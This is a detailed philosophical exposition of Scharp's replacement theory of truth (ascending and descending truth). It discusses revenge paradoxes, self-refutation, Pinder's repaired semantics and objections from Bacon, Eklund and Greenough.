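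Kripke's theory, for example, leaves λ without a truth value, so the theorist can say in the metalanguage that λ is not true in L. If L had a predicate for "not true in L", it would contain a sentence that applies this predicate to itself, and we could prove that the sentence is true in L if and only if it is not. So L cannot express the theorist's claim about λ.

Pinder gives an example of a revenge objection that takes its notion from English alone. A theorist gives up excluded middle for the liar, but English plausibly has a form of negation, perhaps "it is not the case that", which gives a truth whenever the thing described does not fall under the predicate. A liar sentence that uses this negation brings the contradiction back. Scharp thinks most of the important objections to recent theories rely on English in this way. Field's theory, for instance, needs no separate metalanguage, so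 a critic cannot look for the missing notion there.

Such objections can be too easy to make. Beall points out that L is an idealised model, and that a notion defined with the set theory used to build L may have no counterpart in English. He also proves that some notions cannot exist in a language where the truth predicate obeys T-In and T-Out and reasoning by cases is valid. One is an operator N such that, for every sentence p, either p or Np holds, while p and Np together imply everything. If the language had N, it could form a sentence that applies N to the claim that the sentence itself is true, and everything would follow in either case. A theorist can therefore deny that English contains the notion the critic claims to find in it. Scharp describes the dispute as a standoff in *Truth, Revenge, and Internalizability*.

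Scharp insists that a theory of truth should apply to the language in which its author states it. In an interview with Grossi, he says that many of his ideas about truth fit together once he took this requirement seriously.

### Inconsistency and self-refutation

Scharp admires Beall's recipes but complains that they do not explain why revenge happens. They also concentrate on theories that weaken logic, whereas theories that keep classical logic are often self-refuting instead, because they imply that some of their own claims are not true. Scharp explains both revenge and self-refutation by a single logical equivalence.

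Theorists who keep only one of the two truth principles usually keep T-Out, because hardly anyone wants to call the liar sentence λ simply true. In classical logic, T-In implies that λ is true. If λ were not true, then λ would hold, and by T-In it would be true.

But the instance of T-Out for λ is "If λ is true, then λ is not true". This is logically equivalent to λ, just as the corresponding instance for the descending liar is equivalent to δ. If valid reasoning preserves truth, the instance and λ must have the same status. A theorist who refuses to call λ true must therefore refuse to call this instance of T-Out true, which makes the theory self-refuting.

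The theorist can weaken the logic until the equivalence fails. The theory is then consistent only for languages without the classical vocabulary that would restore the equivalence. English seems to have that vocabulary, so the theory would be inconsistent if we applied it to English.

Tim Maudlin's *Truth and Paradox* (2004) is an example of a self-refuting theory. Maudlin rejects T-In and keeps T-Out, which he regards as valid, but he has to accept that some instances of T-Out are not true. Scharp objects that supporters of such a theory cannot call it true, so they need another word, such as "right", to distinguish it from theories that get things wrong. That word can then be used to form a new liar sentence, "This sentence is not right".

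### How ADT avoids both

To avoid revenge paradoxes, Scharp keeps classical logic and denies that valid reasoning preserves descending truth. Since ADT does not weaken logic, it does not need to exclude languages with stronger logical vocabulary. Since logically equivalent sentences can differ in whether they are descending true, every instance of T-Out can be descending true while δ is not.

We can test this with a sentence modelled on Beall's example about buggers. Let τ name the sentence "τ is either not ascending true or unsafe".

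1. Suppose that τ is not ascending true. Then τ holds, and by T-In it is ascending true. So the supposition fails, and τ is ascending true.
2. Suppose that τ is descending true. By T-Out, τ holds. Since τ is ascending true, it must be unsafe. But no unsafe sentence is descending true, so this supposition fails too.
3. So τ is ascending true and not descending true, which makes it unsafe.
4. So τ holds, because it states that it is either not ascending true or unsafe.

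At this point, the philosopher who believed in gaps had to conclude that the sentence was true. But from line 4, ADT implies only that τ is ascending true. We already knew that from line 1, so there is no contradiction.

### Does revenge need a classification?

Bacon doubts that avoiding revenge is much of an achievement for Scharp. He thinks revenge arises only for theorists who say which sentences are paradoxical, because critics can then turn the classification against itself. He thinks safety is too uninformative to classify anything, since ADT doesn't specify which sentences are safe. On this view, Scharp resembles Beall's quietist, and revenge might return if Scharp said more about safety.

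The earlier example about snow shows why Bacon wants more. L* is the sentence "L* is not true, or snow is white but 'snow is white' is not true". Suppose we accept that L* is true if and only if what it states holds.

1. Suppose that L* is not true. Then its first half holds, so L* is true. The supposition fails, so L* is true.
2. So what L* states holds. Its first half does not, so its second half does.
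3. So snow is white, but "snow is white" is not true.

Nobody would accept this conclusion, but T-In and T-Out alone give no reason to reject the starting point rather than the ordinary principle about snow. Scharp relies here on his stipulation that grounded sentences are safe, which is an addition to ADT, not one of its axioms. Read mentions a more general guideline in the book: keep the successors as close to truth as possible by minimizing the number of unsafe sentences.

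Scharp also rejects Bacon's account of revenge. He argues that philosophers who believe in gaps face revenge even though they are not trying to single out the paradoxical sentences, since they usually think that many harmless sentences are also neither true nor false. Theorists who weaken logic and accept every instance of T-In and T-Out face it too. Bacon's account fits only one kind of case under one of Beall's recipes, in which the theorist uses the troublesome notion to classify. Scharp adds that no further detail about safety could bring revenge back, because ADT blocks it by letting equivalent sentences differ in status.

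Scharp is right that revenge does not require a classification, but his claim about further detail is too strong. If we add to ADT the principle that every provable sentence is safe, then δ is safe, because we can prove it. M3 then makes δ descending true, which ADT refutes. Scharp can reject that principle, but he has to examine each proposal about safety separately.

Bacon's suspicion also has some merit. Each of Beall's recipes ends with the complaint that the theorist has not explained how English is consistent. Scharp does not think that "true" in English expresses a consistent concept, so this complaint does not work against ADT. Beall observes that theories meant to revise our language, such as McGee's, usually attract fewer revenge objections than theories meant to describe it. ADT is therefore hard to attack partly because Scharp does not offer it as a description of English.

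### Groundedness and the theory KF

Bacon suggests defining the successors with an existing theory, KF. KF, named after Kripke and Feferman, is a set of axioms for the kind of truth predicate that Kripke constructed. Kripke starts from sentences that do not contain "true". He applies "true" to those that hold, then to sentences that call those sentences true, and so on through infinitely many stages until nothing changes. The result is a fixed point. The smallest fixed point gives truth values to exactly the grounded sentences. Larger ones also give values to some ungrounded sentences, such as the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", which could consistently be either true or false.

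Bacon's proposal would give the successors stronger axioms and the intuitive picture behind groundedness. Scharp rejects it for two reasons.

One objection to KF is that it is self-refuting, meaning that it implies its own untruth. After years of work on the liar, Scharp adopted "nothing ad hoc" as an ideal, though he admits that he has not fully achieved it. He does not want to apologise for a strange logic or a self-refuting theory by calling it the lesson of the liar, as other theorists do. He thinks the liar has no lesson, and compares looking for one to seeing the face of Jesus in the cracks under a bridge, when the cracks show only that the bridge might fail in some situations. He allows that a self-refuting theory might turn out to be the best choice, since the successors only need to do a particular job in semantics, but he doubts that it will.

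His other reason is that KF treats all ungrounded sentences as paradoxical, although many are harmless. Scharp proves that no larger fixed point leaves only the paradoxical sentences without truth values. Let t be the truth-teller and f be the sentence "This sentence is false", which has no value in any fixed point. Consider the sentences "t or f" and "not-t or f".

- If a fixed point makes t true, then "t or f" is true. But "not-t or f" has no value, because its first part is false and its second part has no value.
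- If a fixed point makes t false, then "not-t or f" is true and "t or f" has no value.
- If t has no value, neither compound does.

Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point. Neither compound is paradoxical in this sense, since each is true in some fixed point, but no fixed point gives both a truth value.

This shows that ungrounded sentences need not be paradoxical, but it is a weak objection to KF. The axioms of KF also hold in the larger fixed points, so they leave open whether the truth-teller is true, false or neither. Scharp's case against KF therefore rests mainly on self-refutation. His proof also suggests a difficulty for his own guideline of having as few unsafe sentences as possible, because we might have to choose between two sentences like these with no reason to prefer either.

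### Are unsafe theorems a new form of self-refutation?

Scharp considers self-refutation a serious charge because of its consequences for people who accept a self-refuting theory. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a theory of persons, which explains what people's words mean and what they believe, given the facts about them. Scharp thinks any such theory will include the principles that to believe something is to take it to be true, and that to assert something is to present it as true. Under these principles, no one can rationally and sincerely assert a theory that implies its own untruth.

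ADT seems open to a similar charge, because some of its theorems, including some of its verdicts about paradoxical sentences, are not descending true. For example, ADT proves that τ is unsafe, but "τ is unsafe" is not descending true. If it were, τ would be too, because "τ is unsafe" is one part of the disjunction τ, and by axiom D4 a disjunction is descending true if either of its parts is. But we have proved that τ is not descending true. The descending liar, δ, is a plainer example, because the verdict that δ is not descending true is δ itself.

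In his review, Read makes a similar observation about the sentence "This sentence is false or paradoxical". Scharp's theory counts the sentence as paradoxical, but we cannot infer that it is true that it is paradoxical. Read also complains that Scharp calls Maudlin's theory self-refuting without looking closely at why Maudlin was driven to it or noticing how similar his own theory is. Both men deny that every instance of T-Out is true.

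Bacon had proved in 2015 that this sort of result arises for any theory in classical logic that gives a sufficient condition for T-In and T-Out to hold. Suppose a theory implies that both principles hold for every sentence that is not paradoxical. Let μ name the sentence "μ is paradoxical or not true".

1. Suppose that μ is not paradoxical. Then μ is true if and only if what it states holds.
2. Since μ is not paradoxical, what it states holds if and only if μ is not true.
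3. So μ is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. So μ is paradoxical.
4. So μ holds.

The theory therefore proves both μ and that μ is paradoxical. In ADT, the sufficient condition is being safe, and τ corresponds to μ. Scharp takes Bacon's result to support his own view that revenge paradoxes make theories in classical logic self-refuting.

Scharp answers the charge that ADT is self-refuting by distinguishing three statuses a sentence can have: descending true, ascending true but not descending true, and not ascending true. If the only options were true and not true, a theorem that is not true would have the worst status. In ADT, a theorem that is not descending true can still have the middle status. Scharp therefore proposes that a theory is not self-refuting if it is consistent to hold that none of its theorems has the worst status, and if all of them are rational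 to believe and to assert. He claims that ADT meets this standard because its axioms are descending true and classical reasoning from them never leads to a sentence that is not ascending true.

But rival theories can meet the requirement about status just as easily. If a sentence counts as false when its negation is true, then any consistent theory with classical logic and T-Out proves, for each of its theorems, that the theorem is not false. When the theory proves p, it can also rule out that not-p is true, because T-Out would then give not-p, which contradicts p. Supporters of KF or of Maudlin's theory could therefore treat "neither true nor false" as a middle status and claim that none of their theorems has the worst status, falsity.

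The remaining requirement is that the theorems be rational to assert. The middle status can't explain why δ is rational to assert, since its negation has that status too and ADT supports asserting only δ. Scharp has to say that asserting δ is rational because we can prove it, and his rivals can give the same reason for asserting their untrue theorems. His objection about the word "right" also applies to ADT. We would like a word for what δ has and its negation lacks, but we could construct a liar sentence with that word, as with any device of endorsement.

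Scharp still has one advantage over Maudlin. All the axioms of ADT are descending true, including every instance of T-Out for descending truth, whereas Maudlin has to say that some instances of a principle he endorses are not true. Read's comparison is less apt here, because Scharp does not endorse the T-Out instances he calls untrue, which concern the ordinary concept of truth. The advantage is small, though, because Bacon showed that an equivalent list of axioms for ADT can contain δ.

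### Pinder's revenge paradox

Scharp returns to describing English with a semantics for the ordinary word "true". It lets the interpreter of an utterance read "true" as either "ascending true" or "descending true". Pinder builds a revenge paradox from the choice between these readings.

He defines a new predicate, "true-from-some-context", which applies to a sentence if it counts as true on at least one of the two readings. More exactly, "x is true-from-some-context" is descending true if and only if either "x is ascending true" or "x is descending true" is descending true. It is ascending true if and only if either of those two sentences is ascending true. The new predicate does not depend on which reading the interpreter chooses.

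Let ρ name the sentence "ρ is not true-from-some-context". In Scharp's semantics, "not p" is ascending true if and only if p is not ascending true, and likewise for descending truth. So ρ is ascending true if and only if neither "ρ is ascending true" nor "ρ is descending true" is ascending true.

1. Suppose that ρ is ascending true. Then "ρ is ascending true" is not ascending true.
2. By T-In, whatever holds is ascending true. So ρ is not ascending true, and the supposition fails.
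3. So ρ is not ascending true, and therefore not descending true either.
4. ρ is the negation of "ρ is true-from-some-context". Since ρ is not ascending true, axiom M1 implies that "ρ is true-from-some-context" is descending true.
5. So "ρ is ascending true" or "ρ is descending true" is descending true.
6. By T-Out, ρ is ascending true or descending true, which contradicts line 3.

One might answer that English has no such predicate. Pinder replies that we can add it, or point at its definition and say "What I'm saying now doesn't fall under this". The hyphenated phrase is a single new term, and the derivation does not depend on its parts. So it also doesn't help to object that one cannot build a fixed predicate out of a word whose interpretation varies, just as one cannot use "I from Alice's perspective" to refer to Alice.

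A more promising answer is that truth-from-some-context is another inconsistent concept, which we should replace as we replaced truth. Pinder objects that the derivation also uses Scharp's own idea of two standards for reading "true". Scharp proved that ADT is consistent, but not that it remains consistent when combined with his semantics for "true", so he cannot assume that the new predicate is the source of the paradox. Pinder adds that anyone who understands that a sentence can be true by one standard and not by another can also understand what it means for a sentence to be true by some standard. He compares the two concepts to north and east, where we could not keep one and discard the other.

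### The repaired semantics, AD*

Pinder's *Not Wanted* (2019) later showed that Scharp's semantics is inconsistent even without the new predicate, because of its clause for negation. For every unsafe sentence p, the clause makes "not p" descending true but not ascending true, which is impossible.

The ordinary liar is enough to show this. When "true" in λ is read as "descending true", the sentence "λ is true" is not descending true, because if it were, T-Out would make λ descending true, and a descending liar never is. By the clause for negation, "λ is not true" is then descending true. But that sentence is λ, which Scharp said was unsafe. Pinder also derives that λ is not ascending true, so λ is descending true without being ascending true, which is impossible for any sentence. He notes that Scharp missed the problem because he relied on λ's resemblance to the descending liar instead of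 applying his own clauses to it.

Pinder's repaired version, AD*, changes only negation:

- "Not p" is ascending true if and only if p is not descending true.
- "Not p" is descending true if and only if p is not ascending true.

The negation of an unsafe sentence is now unsafe too, as we would expect. The first clause corresponds to M1. The second corresponds to the companion form of M1, which Scharp states in his 2010 draft. Pinder does not find this form among the book's axioms and thinks they do not imply it. Applying M1 to "not p" tells us only that "not p" is descending true exactly when "not not p" is not ascending true. We cannot replace "not not p" with p, since equivalent sentences can differ in status. Bacon's model shows that Scharp can add the companion form consistently.

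AD* also blocks the revenge paradox. The sentence ρ is now ascending true if and only if neither "ρ is ascending true" nor "ρ is descending true" is descending true. The supposition in line 1 therefore implies only that "ρ is ascending true" is not descending true. We cannot conclude from this that ρ is not ascending true, because that step requires T-In, which descending truth lacks.

Pinder proves that ρ is unsafe, like the other liars. Suppose that ρ is not ascending true. Then, by its new condition, at least one of the sentences "ρ is ascending true" and "ρ is descending true" is descending true, and by T-Out that sentence holds. Since every descending true sentence is ascending true, ρ is ascending true in either case, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose that ρ is descending true. The new clause for negation implies that "ρ is ascending true" is not ascending true, so by T-In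 ρ is not ascending true. But then ρ is not descending true, which again contradicts the supposition.

### Doubts that remain

Pinder thinks nobody may ever be able to rule out revenge against AD*. People can always add new words to a natural language, and one of them might have ascending and descending truth conditions that conflict with ADT. No one has yet found such a word, and every semantic theory for a whole natural language is open to the same doubt.

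A more pressing worry concerns the existing English words "and", "or" and "if". AD* keeps Scharp's clauses for these words, which are stronger than anything in ADT. The clauses make "p and q" ascending true if and only if both parts are, and "p or q" descending true if and only if at least one part is. Pinder concludes that the consistency of ADT does not guarantee that of AD*, and that there may be paradoxes AD* cannot handle.

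This is too cautious, because the clauses already contradict the axioms of ADT. The clause for "and" fails for α and not-α, which are both ascending true although their conjunction is not. The clause for "or" fails for "δ or not-δ", which is descending true although neither part is. Pinder may have missed the conflict over "and" because he states ADT's axiom about ascending true conjunctions in reverse, from the parts to the whole.

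He does notice a contradiction with the clause for "if". Under that clause, a conditional is descending true if and only if its second part is descending true whenever its first part is. Let σ name the sentence "If σ is descending true, then σ is not descending true".

1. If σ were descending true, T-Out would give us σ, and it would follow that σ is not descending true. So σ is not descending true.
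2. So "σ is descending true" is not descending true, by T-Out again.
3. A conditional whose first part is not descending true meets the clause automatically. So σ is descending true, which contradicts line 1.

Pinder does not press this example, because Scharp had not discussed conditionals.

Pinder sees two possible remedies, strengthening ADT or weakening the semantics. Strengthening ADT cannot remove contradictions that its axioms already produce, so the semantic clauses have to change. Pinder doubts that weaker clauses would be enough, because a semantic theory must state necessary and sufficient conditions for each sentence to have each status. Such conditions exist for individual sentences, but they are difficult to derive from the statuses of the sentences' parts, which is the compositionality problem Elohim raised. Scharp would need clauses that use more information about the parts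 than whether they are ascending true or descending true, and he would have to prove that those clauses are consistent with ADT.

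## What happens to the word "true" and to the concepts tied to it?

Scharp wants a few specialists to adopt ascending and descending truth, and everyone else to keep using the word "true". He therefore also needs a theory of "true" that explains how people can use the word so successfully when its rules are inconsistent.

In the draft, Scharp sets several conditions on a theory of inconsistent concepts. It must treat the concept as inconsistent rather than find a hidden feature that makes it consistent. It must not imply that people who use the word are reasoning badly, and it must allow people who know about the inconsistency to keep using the word sensibly. It should also cover concepts like "rable", which are inconsistent only because of how the world is. Since Scharp regards the concept of truth as defective, he wants to explain the word "true" without using that concept, so he uses ascending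 truth and descending truth instead.

### A word that depends on who is judging

Scharp thinks that people who talk about truth mistake two properties, ascending truth and descending truth, for one. He borrows an idea from the philosopher John MacFarlane, who proposed very tentatively that words for confused concepts are assessment-sensitive. Whether a claim made with such a word is true can depend on the perspective from which it is assessed. If Fred mistakes two ants for one, for example, what he says about "it" may be true from a perspective on which he is talking about one of the ants and false from a perspective on which he is talking about the other.

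A word is assessment-sensitive if what it applies to depends on the context of the person judging a use of it. Some philosophers think "fun" is assessment-sensitive. On their view, if Mel says that a festival is fun, a listener who enjoys festivals can correctly judge his claim true, while a listener who hates them can correctly judge the same claim false, because the two use different scales of enjoyment. For "true", the judge's context supplies either an ascending or a descending standard, and the judge reads the word as "ascending true" or "descending true" accordingly.

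Scharp rejects two simpler accounts: that "true" is ambiguous between the two successors, and that it works like "I", which refers to different people depending on who says it. Both make the content of a claim depend on which successor suits the situation. The speaker in front of the projector may be unable to find out what is on the blackboard, so neither speaker nor hearer would know what the speaker had said. Scharp requires that speakers be able to work out what their sentences express, and calls this the Gricean Condition, after the philosopher Paul Grice. Assessment-sensitivity meets this condition because the content of the claim stays the same and only the verdict on it varies.

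Another simple theory is that nothing is true, since no single property fits the rules for the word. Scharp objects that this theory would absurdly count the argument "'Snow is white' is true, so 'grass is purple' is true" as valid, because its premise could never be true while its conclusion was false.

This gives Scharp an answer to Asay, who complains that Edna asserts something she believes is mistaken when she agrees with Ned that "Free will and determinism are compatible" is true. Ned's sentence contains no semantic words, so it is safe, and the result is the same under both standards. If free will and determinism are compatible, Edna's "Yes, that's true" is correct from every context.

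### The liar judged from two contexts

The two standards yield different results for unsafe sentences. In an example from Scharp's draft, Ned writes on an otherwise blank blackboard that the sentence on the blackboard is not true. This is the liar sentence, λ.

Suppose Clancy judges λ by the descending standard and so reads it as the descending liar, δ. ADT proves that δ is not descending true, so Clancy should say that Ned's sentence is not true, which repeats what Ned wrote. Suppose someone else judges λ by the ascending standard and so reads it as the ascending liar, α. ADT proves that α is ascending true, so this person should say that Ned's sentence is true.

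Neither judge reaches a contradiction. Clancy has asserted what λ states, but he cannot call λ true, because that step uses T-In, which fails by his standard. The other judge has called λ true but cannot assert what it states, because that step uses T-Out, which fails by the ascending standard. Scharp counts an argument as valid only if it works by every standard, so the original derivation of the contradiction is invalid at both its T-Out and T-In steps.

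The theory also gives the sentence an ascending and a descending truth condition under each reading. Both liars are ascending true and not descending true, so λ has the same pair of statuses whichever standard the judge uses. (This takes for granted Pinder's repair to the clause for negation.)

A simpler theory, non-indexical contextualism, has no role for a judge. It treats "true" as "ascending true" when the question is whether a sentence is ascending true, and as "descending true" when the question is whether it is descending true. Scharp says he would prefer this theory if the one with a judge were not more versatile. He chooses the latter because of the truth-teller, "This sentence is true".

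| Sentence | Status by the ascending standard | Status by the descending standard | Status on the simpler theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" is true | Descending true | Descending true | Descending true |
| The liar | Ascending true only | Ascending true only | Ascending true only |
| The truth-teller | Descending true | Not ascending true | Ascending true only |

The simpler theory gives the liar and the truth-teller the same status, although only the liar is paradoxical. The assessment-sensitive theory distinguishes them. Scharp calls this a big point in its favour and tentatively adopts the theory, and Eklund reports that Scharp also favours it in the published book. But the results for the truth-teller depend on the model that Scharp built to prove ADT consistent. He says he does not know whether they follow from ADT itself, so the advantage may come from the model rather than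 from ADT.

### Mistakes that speakers make with "true"

On this theory, people sometimes fail to endorse what they think they are endorsing. In another of Scharp's examples, Sherri tells Terri that Frink's theory is true, but neither knows that one of its sentences is paradoxical. Both assume Sherri is committed to everything in the theory. But T-Out is not valid for the paradoxical sentence, so she is not committed to that sentence. Scharp thinks most such mistakes happen in casual conversation and have no practical effect.

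He also proposes a rule for when "true" is appropriate, based on the linguist Craige Roberts's theory of conversation, in which participants share assumptions and try to answer a question. They may say "true" unless they share the assumption that the question requires them to distinguish ascending truth from descending truth. People discussing whether to trust a friend don't need the distinction, but linguists who want a semantics for the language they are working in do, and should know that they do. Someone who stumbles on a paradoxical sentence without realising it has not used "true" inappropriately.

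### The evidence from ordinary speech

Philosophers usually defend assessment-sensitivity by pointing to two habits of speakers, faultless disagreement and retraction. In a faultless disagreement, two people may argue about whether stewed rhubarb is tasty, and we may feel that neither has made a mistake. In a retraction, a man of twenty who no longer likes a drink he loved at ten may say that he was wrong to call it tasty.

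In his 2018 replies, Scharp admits that "true" fails both tests. When one person says "That's true" and another says "No, it's not", neither suggests that both may be right. As for retraction, he finds it hard to make sense of the idea that someone's standards for truth might change. He says that if we had only the usual linguistic evidence, his theory would make "horrible predictions" and no one should accept it.

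Scharp's case that "true" is assessment-sensitive starts from the claim that truth is an inconsistent concept. According to the draft, the word is assessment-sensitive partly because people reason more or less classically and speak languages that can describe their own sentences. Most speakers have never noticed that a word governed by T-In and T-Out causes trouble under these conditions, so they use "true" as if it were consistent and show none of the usual signs of assessment-sensitivity. Scharp prefers this explanation to the claim that speakers do not know what their own words mean, which he attributes to theories on which "true" is ambiguous or works like "I".

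That contrast is less sharp than he needs it to be. Someone who didn't realise that what counts as fun varies from person to person would seem to have missed something about the meaning of "fun". If "true" also depends on the judge, nearly everyone has missed something similar about its meaning. The explanation from ignorance also protects the theory from evidence that would normally count against it.

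Scharp makes one prediction that linguists could test. He expects that close study of the word "true" will show that speakers' judgments about it are inconsistent, including judgments they are certain of, and that no hidden factor reconciles them. If linguists reject his theory after their standard tests, he will defer to them. But finding inconsistent judgments would not show that "true" is assessment-sensitive, because other theories can accommodate them.

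### Could "true" simply be indeterminate?

Eklund prefers a simpler theory, on which "true" is semantically indeterminate, meaning that it has several acceptable interpretations and the way people use it does not select one of them. He thinks that a word such as "true" refers to whatever satisfies most of its constitutive principles, weighted by importance, and that more than one candidate may do this equally well.

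There are two ways to define a valid argument for an indeterminate language:

- **Global validity:** if the premises are true on every acceptable interpretation, so is the conclusion.
- **Local validity:** on each acceptable interpretation, if the premises are true, so is the conclusion.

Global validity requires giving up some of classical logic once the language contains a word like "determinately". For example, the argument from p to "determinately p" is globally valid, but "if p, then determinately p" can fail, so conditional proof is no longer reliable. Scharp sets global validity aside for this sort of reason. Local validity preserves classical logic, and Eklund points out that Scharp's book raises no objection to it. Scharp said only that it does not compete with his own theory, which adds more detail. Someone could therefore accept the indeterminacy and reject the added detail. Indeterminacy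 also does not require truth to be an inconsistent concept, so the theory of the word "true" gives no special support to Scharp's diagnosis.

Scharp replies that his theory implies the indeterminacy view with local validity, and that he prefers his theory because it is the best semantic theory consistent with that view. He complains that Eklund offers no semantic theory to compare with it. He also reads Eklund as arguing that inconsistency can't be a reason to think "true" is indeterminate, since there are other reasons to think so, which would be a bad argument.

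Eklund argues that we can explain how the word "true" behaves without the inconsistency view, and Scharp's reply does not refute this. Scharp's theory and the indeterminacy view agree that the liar derivation fails because T-Out is false on one reading of "true" and T-In is false on the other. They differ over what it means to have two readings. Scharp holds that a judge's context selects one of them. In his example, Clancy decides to use the descending standard. But an ordinary speaker who has never heard of the two standards has not chosen either, and the draft does not explain what would select one for them. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see how an ordinary judgment about λ differs from one made with an indeterminate word. Scharp can fairly ask when someone who accepts indeterminacy may assert a sentence whose truth is indeterminate, and Eklund agrees that the indeterminacy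 view needs to address this.

### Revising a concept and replacing it

For people to keep the word "true" in ordinary life while specialists use ascending and descending truth, adding the two new concepts must leave people's other concepts unchanged. Greenough doubts that it does. He finds in Scharp's work a Concept Identity Principle, on which a concept's set of constitutive principles determines which concept it is. Truth and ascending truth must then be different concepts, because T-Out is constitutive of truth but not of ascending truth.

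Greenough thinks Scharp never argued for the claim that a concept cannot survive a change in its principles, and suggests alternatives. Words survive large changes in meaning, so perhaps concepts survive changes in their principles. A concept might persist while its principles change, or it might consist of successive stages, each with its own principles. On either view, we could revise the concept of truth instead of replacing it.

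In his replies, Scharp accepts the principle, which he considers clearer than any alternative. He asks how far such changes can go if concepts can survive them, and whether truth would still be truth if we rejected all its principles or adopted a new one on which only potatoes can be true. He also argues that the case for new concepts does not depend on the principle. If truth could survive the loss of T-Out, it would resemble ascending truth, and semanticists would still need something like descending truth to go with it.

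Scharp's principle seems to rule out revision entirely, since any change in the principles yields a new concept. He makes room for a limited kind of revision by using the idea that principles are constitutive to different degrees, and that only those above a threshold help to determine the concept. Suppose that the threshold is 80% and that two principles for "bachelor" each stand at 90% for some speaker:

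- All bachelors are unmarried adult men.
- All unmarried adult men are bachelors.

The speaker then wonders whether the Pope is a bachelor, and becomes less sure that the second principle is part of what the word means. If the speaker's confidence drops to 85%, it is still above the threshold, so the speaker has revised the concept but kept it. If it drops to 70%, the principle no longer counts as constitutive, and the speaker has replaced the old concept with a new one.

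The example shows how revision is possible, but it makes the difference between revision and replacement depend on where we put the threshold. A fall from 99% to 81% would be a revision, while a fall from 80.5% to 79.5% would produce a new concept. Scharp gives no reason to choose 80% over any other figure. But this hardly matters for truth, because giving up T-Out altogether takes it below any reasonable threshold.

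### Does replacement spread?

Greenough uses the identity principle to argue that Scharp must replace far more than truth. We ordinarily accept that if a sentence is provable, it is true. Scharp's book offers the counterpart that if a sentence is provable, it is ascending true. (He cannot use "descending true" here, since we can prove δ.) But Greenough takes the original principle to be constitutive of the concept of proof. On his view, exchanging it for the counterpart gives us a new concept of proof, which needs a new word, such as "provable1".

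The same reasoning applies to belief and assertion, which Scharp also links to the successors. Greenough adds knowledge, evidence, probability, reference, meaning and necessity, which all have constitutive ties to truth, and then the concepts tied to those. The replacements might then include every concept of central interest to philosophy.

Scharp answers that a principle is constitutive only for a particular concept. Suppose that someone says snow is white but denies that "snow is white" is true. We would wonder what they mean by "true", but not what they mean by "snow", although the claim they deny contains both words. Similarly, if a friend says that cats are complex robots, we might wonder what she means by "cat" or "robot", but not by "complex". Scharp stipulates that the link between proof and ascending truth is constitutive for ascending truth. It is not constitutive for proof, since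 people who talk about proofs have never heard of ascending truth. He is therefore adding principles for two new concepts without changing the principles of the old ones.

This is a good answer to the argument as Greenough states it. Adding a new concept to a language need not alter the existing ones, just as coining a word for a new shade of red does not change what "colour" means. But a difficulty remains if "whatever is provable is true" is constitutive for proof as well as for truth. By the descending standard, that principle is false of δ, which is provable but not descending true. Proof would then have a constitutive principle that can fail, which looks very like the defect Scharp finds in truth. He concedes something similar about belief and assertion, which he ultimately considers inconsistent, though he says this rests on separate evidence.

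Scharp can accept all this because he does not think that every inconsistent concept needs replacing. Greenough warns that Scharp would have to replace every vague word in English, such as "yellow". In a long series of patches that runs from yellow to red, with each imperceptibly different from the next, one might think it constitutive of "yellow" that if one patch is yellow, so is the next. It would follow that the patch at the red end is yellow. Scharp replies that he would have to replace a vague concept only if its inconsistency stopped it from serving one of its purposes. He also doubts that such principles are constitutive, because people violate them so often.

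### Knowledge as a test case

Knowledge is a harder case than it first seems for Scharp's claim that replacing truth need not lead us to replace related concepts, because knowledge has a paradox of its own. According to Greenough, Scharp's book defines knowing that p as believing p with justification, where p is the case. This definition does not mention truth, so replacing truth leaves it unchanged. But the paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, uses two principles about knowledge itself: a known sentence holds, and a sentence we have proved is known. Let κ name the sentence "κ is not known". A contradiction follows as it did for devices of endorsement. The first principle lets us prove κ, so by the second κ is known, which is what κ denies.

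Greenough considers several ways for Scharp to respond. Since the identity principle rules out keeping the concept of knowledge and changing its rules, three remain:

- **One successor linked to ascending truth.** Whatever we prove is known in the new sense, but what is known need only be ascending true.
- **One successor linked to descending truth.** Whatever is known in the new sense holds, but we may infer that a sentence is known only if we have proved that it is descending true.
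- **Two successors.** Whatever is "descending known" holds, and whatever we prove is "ascending known". Neither principle mentions the successors to truth.

Greenough expects Scharp to choose a single successor to knowledge, on the principle that we should change as little as possible, but Scharp leans towards two. The successor linked to ascending truth would allow someone to know both a sentence and its negation, since α and its negation are both ascending true. The successor linked to descending truth would not let us infer that we know δ, even though we have proved it. More generally, Scharp distrusts attempts to solve one paradox with the solution to another, and he designed the notion of safety only for sentences about truth. He regards his answer as partial, because knowledge is subject to other paradoxes too. Fitch's paradox, for instance, is an argument from the claim that every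 truth can be known to the claim that every truth is known.

So Greenough is right that replacement is likely to go well beyond truth, but wrong about why. Knowledge needs successors because its own principles conflict, and because the conflict interferes with attempts to say which claims about knowledge we know, not because knowledge is linked to truth. Scharp's reply therefore holds for knowledge, but it doesn't reduce the work, because someone still has to examine each concept separately and then work out how the successors fit together.

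If a sentence is descending known, it holds, and by T-In it is ascending true. But the proposed principles don't imply that it is descending true, so the matching names don't show how the concepts are related. A theorist who expects descending knowledge to imply descending truth, as knowledge was supposed to imply truth, would have to add that principle and check that the result is consistent.

### Greenough's plan with one successor

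Greenough proposes a smaller change, which is to keep the concept of truth and the word "true", even where paradoxes arise, but drop T-Out. Descending truth would be the only new concept, and we would use it to endorse claims.

Greenough argues for dropping T-Out instead of T-In. As with devices of endorsement, the paradox requires only T-Out and the rule that once we have proved a sentence, we may conclude that it is true. This rule is weaker than T-In, so we could drop T-In and keep the rule, but the paradox would remain. If we drop T-Out, we can keep both T-In and the rule. He concludes that dropping T-Out does less damage.

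Scharp objects to Greenough's plan because he thinks reasons like these will not lead ordinary people to change how they use "true". He imagines a worldwide public service campaign telling them to stop. His own plan requires only a handful of specialists to learn two new words. He also argues that Greenough's plan would leave us without our current concept of truth, which is extremely useful and almost never causes trouble. He thinks people would immediately invent an identical concept, much as engineers would bring back Newtonian mass if they had to design bridges with relativity.

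Giving up T-Out would be a considerable loss, because calling a claim true would no longer commit a speaker to it. The revised word would also apply to both λ and its negation. T-In alone implies that λ is true. The negation of λ follows, so by T-In it is true as well.

Both of Scharp's objections are weaker if Greenough asks only specialists to adopt the revised concept, because everyone else could go on using "true" as before. But the plan would then hardly differ from Scharp's. Specialists would have one predicate with T-In and another with T-Out, and would call the first "true" instead of "ascending true". Greenough could claim that they had saved the word "true", but Scharp could answer that they had given it a technical sense that ordinary speakers would find baffling.

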